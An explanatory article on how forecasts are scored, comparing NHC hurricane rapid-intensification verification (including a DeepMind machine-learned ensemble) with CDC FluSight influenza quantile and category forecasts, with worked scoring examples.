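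The official forecast has changed a great deal since 2020. Poyer, Komaromi and colleagues (2025), in *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Annual Report 2024*, put its hit rate for Atlantic rapid intensification in 2024 at about 65%, with a precision of about 60%. Much of the gain in hit rate probably came from forecasting rapid intensification more readily. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *2024 NHC Verification Report Preview*, counted 34 episodes that year. With 241 one-day forecasts, the false-alarm rate was therefore about 7%, compared with 0.5% in 2016–2020. If forecasters' confidence followed bell curves of equal width for events and non-events, their earlier level of skill would have let them catch about half of the episodes at the 2024 false-alarm rate. The remaining improvement seems to come from better discrimination between events and non-events, but the evidence for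 it is overlapping episodes from nine storms.

For 2023–2025, Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecast had a higher hit rate and a better *critical success index* (hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms) than any of the models they compared. But the comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. Leaving out false alarms for storms that never did makes every forecast look more precise. The 2025 report doesn't score the probabilities.

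The forecast in knots can warn earlier because it reaches further ahead than the index, whose probabilities cover at most the 72 hours after the forecast is issued. Five days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, when it was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, the NHC forecast 125 knots over the west of the island. According to Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the NHC then gave almost three days' notice of a landfall at Category 5, the highest category. Melissa came ashore with winds of 160 knots. It is the NHC's showcase example, though, and four months earlier forecasters underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

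### Machine-learned hurricane models

In 2025 the NHC used machine-learned models in its operations for the first time. The most useful was an ensemble from Google DeepMind, which its developers trained on global weather data and on 45 years of cyclone records (Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025)). Cangialosi and colleagues compared the mean of its members with other forecasts for the same Atlantic storms, leaving out the first two storms of the season:

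| Mean absolute error in knots | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind ensemble mean | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HWRF, a physics-based hurricane model | 12.5 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 25.9 |
| Climatology and persistence | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

The DeepMind model was about as accurate as the official forecast and far more accurate than HWRF. But *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that for rapid intensification alone, DeepMind and HWRF had nearly the same hit rate and precision, and the official forecast beat both. Average error is therefore a poor guide to which model catches sudden strengthening. This is probably because an ensemble mean shows a jump of 30 knots only if most members have it at the same time. DeMaria and colleagues found the same weakness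 in equally weighted consensus models, which caught only 3% of Atlantic cases in 2016–2020.

The ensemble's individual members could supply a probability instead of a mean. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin write that ensembles of this kind, together with better regional models, made forecasters more confident about issuing aggressive forecasts. That suggests the spread of the ensemble influenced the forecast in knots, although the verification reports include scores only for the ensemble mean. The University of Wisconsin (2026) also publishes probabilities from a machine-learning model, AI-RI, beside those of the index, for the same eight rates.

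### Influenza admissions as quantiles

CDC has run FluSight, a forecasting challenge, since the 2013–14 influenza season. Teams from universities, companies and health departments submit forecasts each week during the season, and CDC combines them into an ensemble. The main target is weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, nationally and in each state, up to about a month ahead. Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%.

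CDC grades the quantiles with the *weighted interval score*. The quantiles form a median m and K pairs, and each pair marks the ends of an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. For an outcome y, the score is

[½|y − m| + Σ (α/2 × (u − l) + distance from y to the interval)] / (K + ½),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside the interval, and lower scores are better. The score equals twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles, so it approximates the CRPS and rewards honest forecasts.

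Suppose a state of 10 million people has 500 admissions this week. Two teams each forecast a median of 500 for a later week and submit a single 90% interval. The first team's interval runs from 300 to 800, and the second's from 300 to 1,300.

| Admissions in the later week | Score, interval up to 800 | Score, interval up to 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 | 33 |
| 1,200 | 517 | 267 |

The wider interval is the better choice if the chance of a jump to 1,200 is above about 6%. The score therefore rewards a team that recognizes the risk of a surge, even when its median stays at 500.

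A raw score also gives most of the weight to large states and the weeks near the peak. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) scored hospital forecasts on a logarithmic scale in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, their review of ten seasons. On that scale, a doubling from 20 to 40 admissions counts about as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000, so the start of a wave matters about as much as its height.

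### Influenza as categories of change

Teams can also forecast the change in admissions by giving probabilities for five categories: large decrease, decrease, stable, increase and large increase. CDC defines the categories by the change in admissions per 100,000 people, with wider limits for weeks further ahead.

The usual score for ordered categories is the *ranked probability score*. It adds up the Brier scores at the four dividing lines between the categories, so it is the CRPS for a forecast in categories. Suppose two teams each give 20% to "large increase" and 20% to "stable", but the first puts its remaining 60% on "increase" and the second on "decrease". If a large increase happens, the first team's score is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and the second's is 0.6² + 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.64. The logarithmic score would be the same for both teams, because it depends only on the probability given to the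 category that occurred.

The quantiles already contain most of this information. If a large increase in the example means at least 300 more admissions, the team whose interval ends at 800 gives it a 5% chance, and the team whose interval ends at 1,300 gives it a higher one. A team that derives both forecasts from one predictive distribution gives the same warning twice, although the category is easier to read. The categories cover the same weeks as the quantiles, so they can't warn further ahead. They could warn better if a team built a separate model for them, as hurricane researchers did. But readers can't tell whether they do by comparing a weighted interval score in admissions with a ranked probability score on a scale from 0 to 4.

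### Forecasts when epidemics turn

FluSight's baseline is a persistence forecast centred on the latest week's admissions. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), 6 of 23 models beat it in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The ensemble ranked second and then fifth, but it was less accurate at longer lead times and when admissions changed quickly. Hines and colleagues extend the record to 2024–25 and find that the ensemble was among the best forecasts every year and that no type of model was consistently ahead. A model can rank well over a whole season and still forecast the start of growth poorly, because most weeks are not turning points.

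The COVID-19 Forecast Hub shows how large that gap can be. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started it in 2020 and worked with CDC to collect the same kind of quantile forecasts for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. In the evaluation of its case forecasts described earlier, most models beat the baseline overall and combined forecasts did best. But the forecasts were worst when cases were rising or falling rapidly, and more than half of the outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals while waves were growing. If most of those outcomes were above the intervals, as seems likely during growth, cases exceeded the 97.5% quantile perhaps half the time, instead of the expected one time in forty.

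A forecast of the chance of a large increase, read from those same quantiles, would have failed at the same moments. The predictive distribution itself was wrong, so asking for categories instead of quantiles would not have fixed the problem. Better early data might help. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University reports that adding emergency department visits improved its 2024–25 influenza forecasts more than adding Google search data or wastewater measurements did.

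Forecasting a peak's height can also be easier than forecasting when each disease will rise. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall respiratory disease peak fell within the range CDC gave in August, but that the individual diseases did not behave as its experts had expected. A hospital could have used that range to plan its total number of beds, but not to decide when to open an influenza ward.

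A fairer test of the influenza categories would convert each team's quantiles into probabilities for the five categories and compare their scores with those of the team's own category forecasts, using only the weeks just before growth began. Each state has only one or two such weeks in a season, and neighbouring states often have them at the same time, so a clear answer would require many seasons of data.
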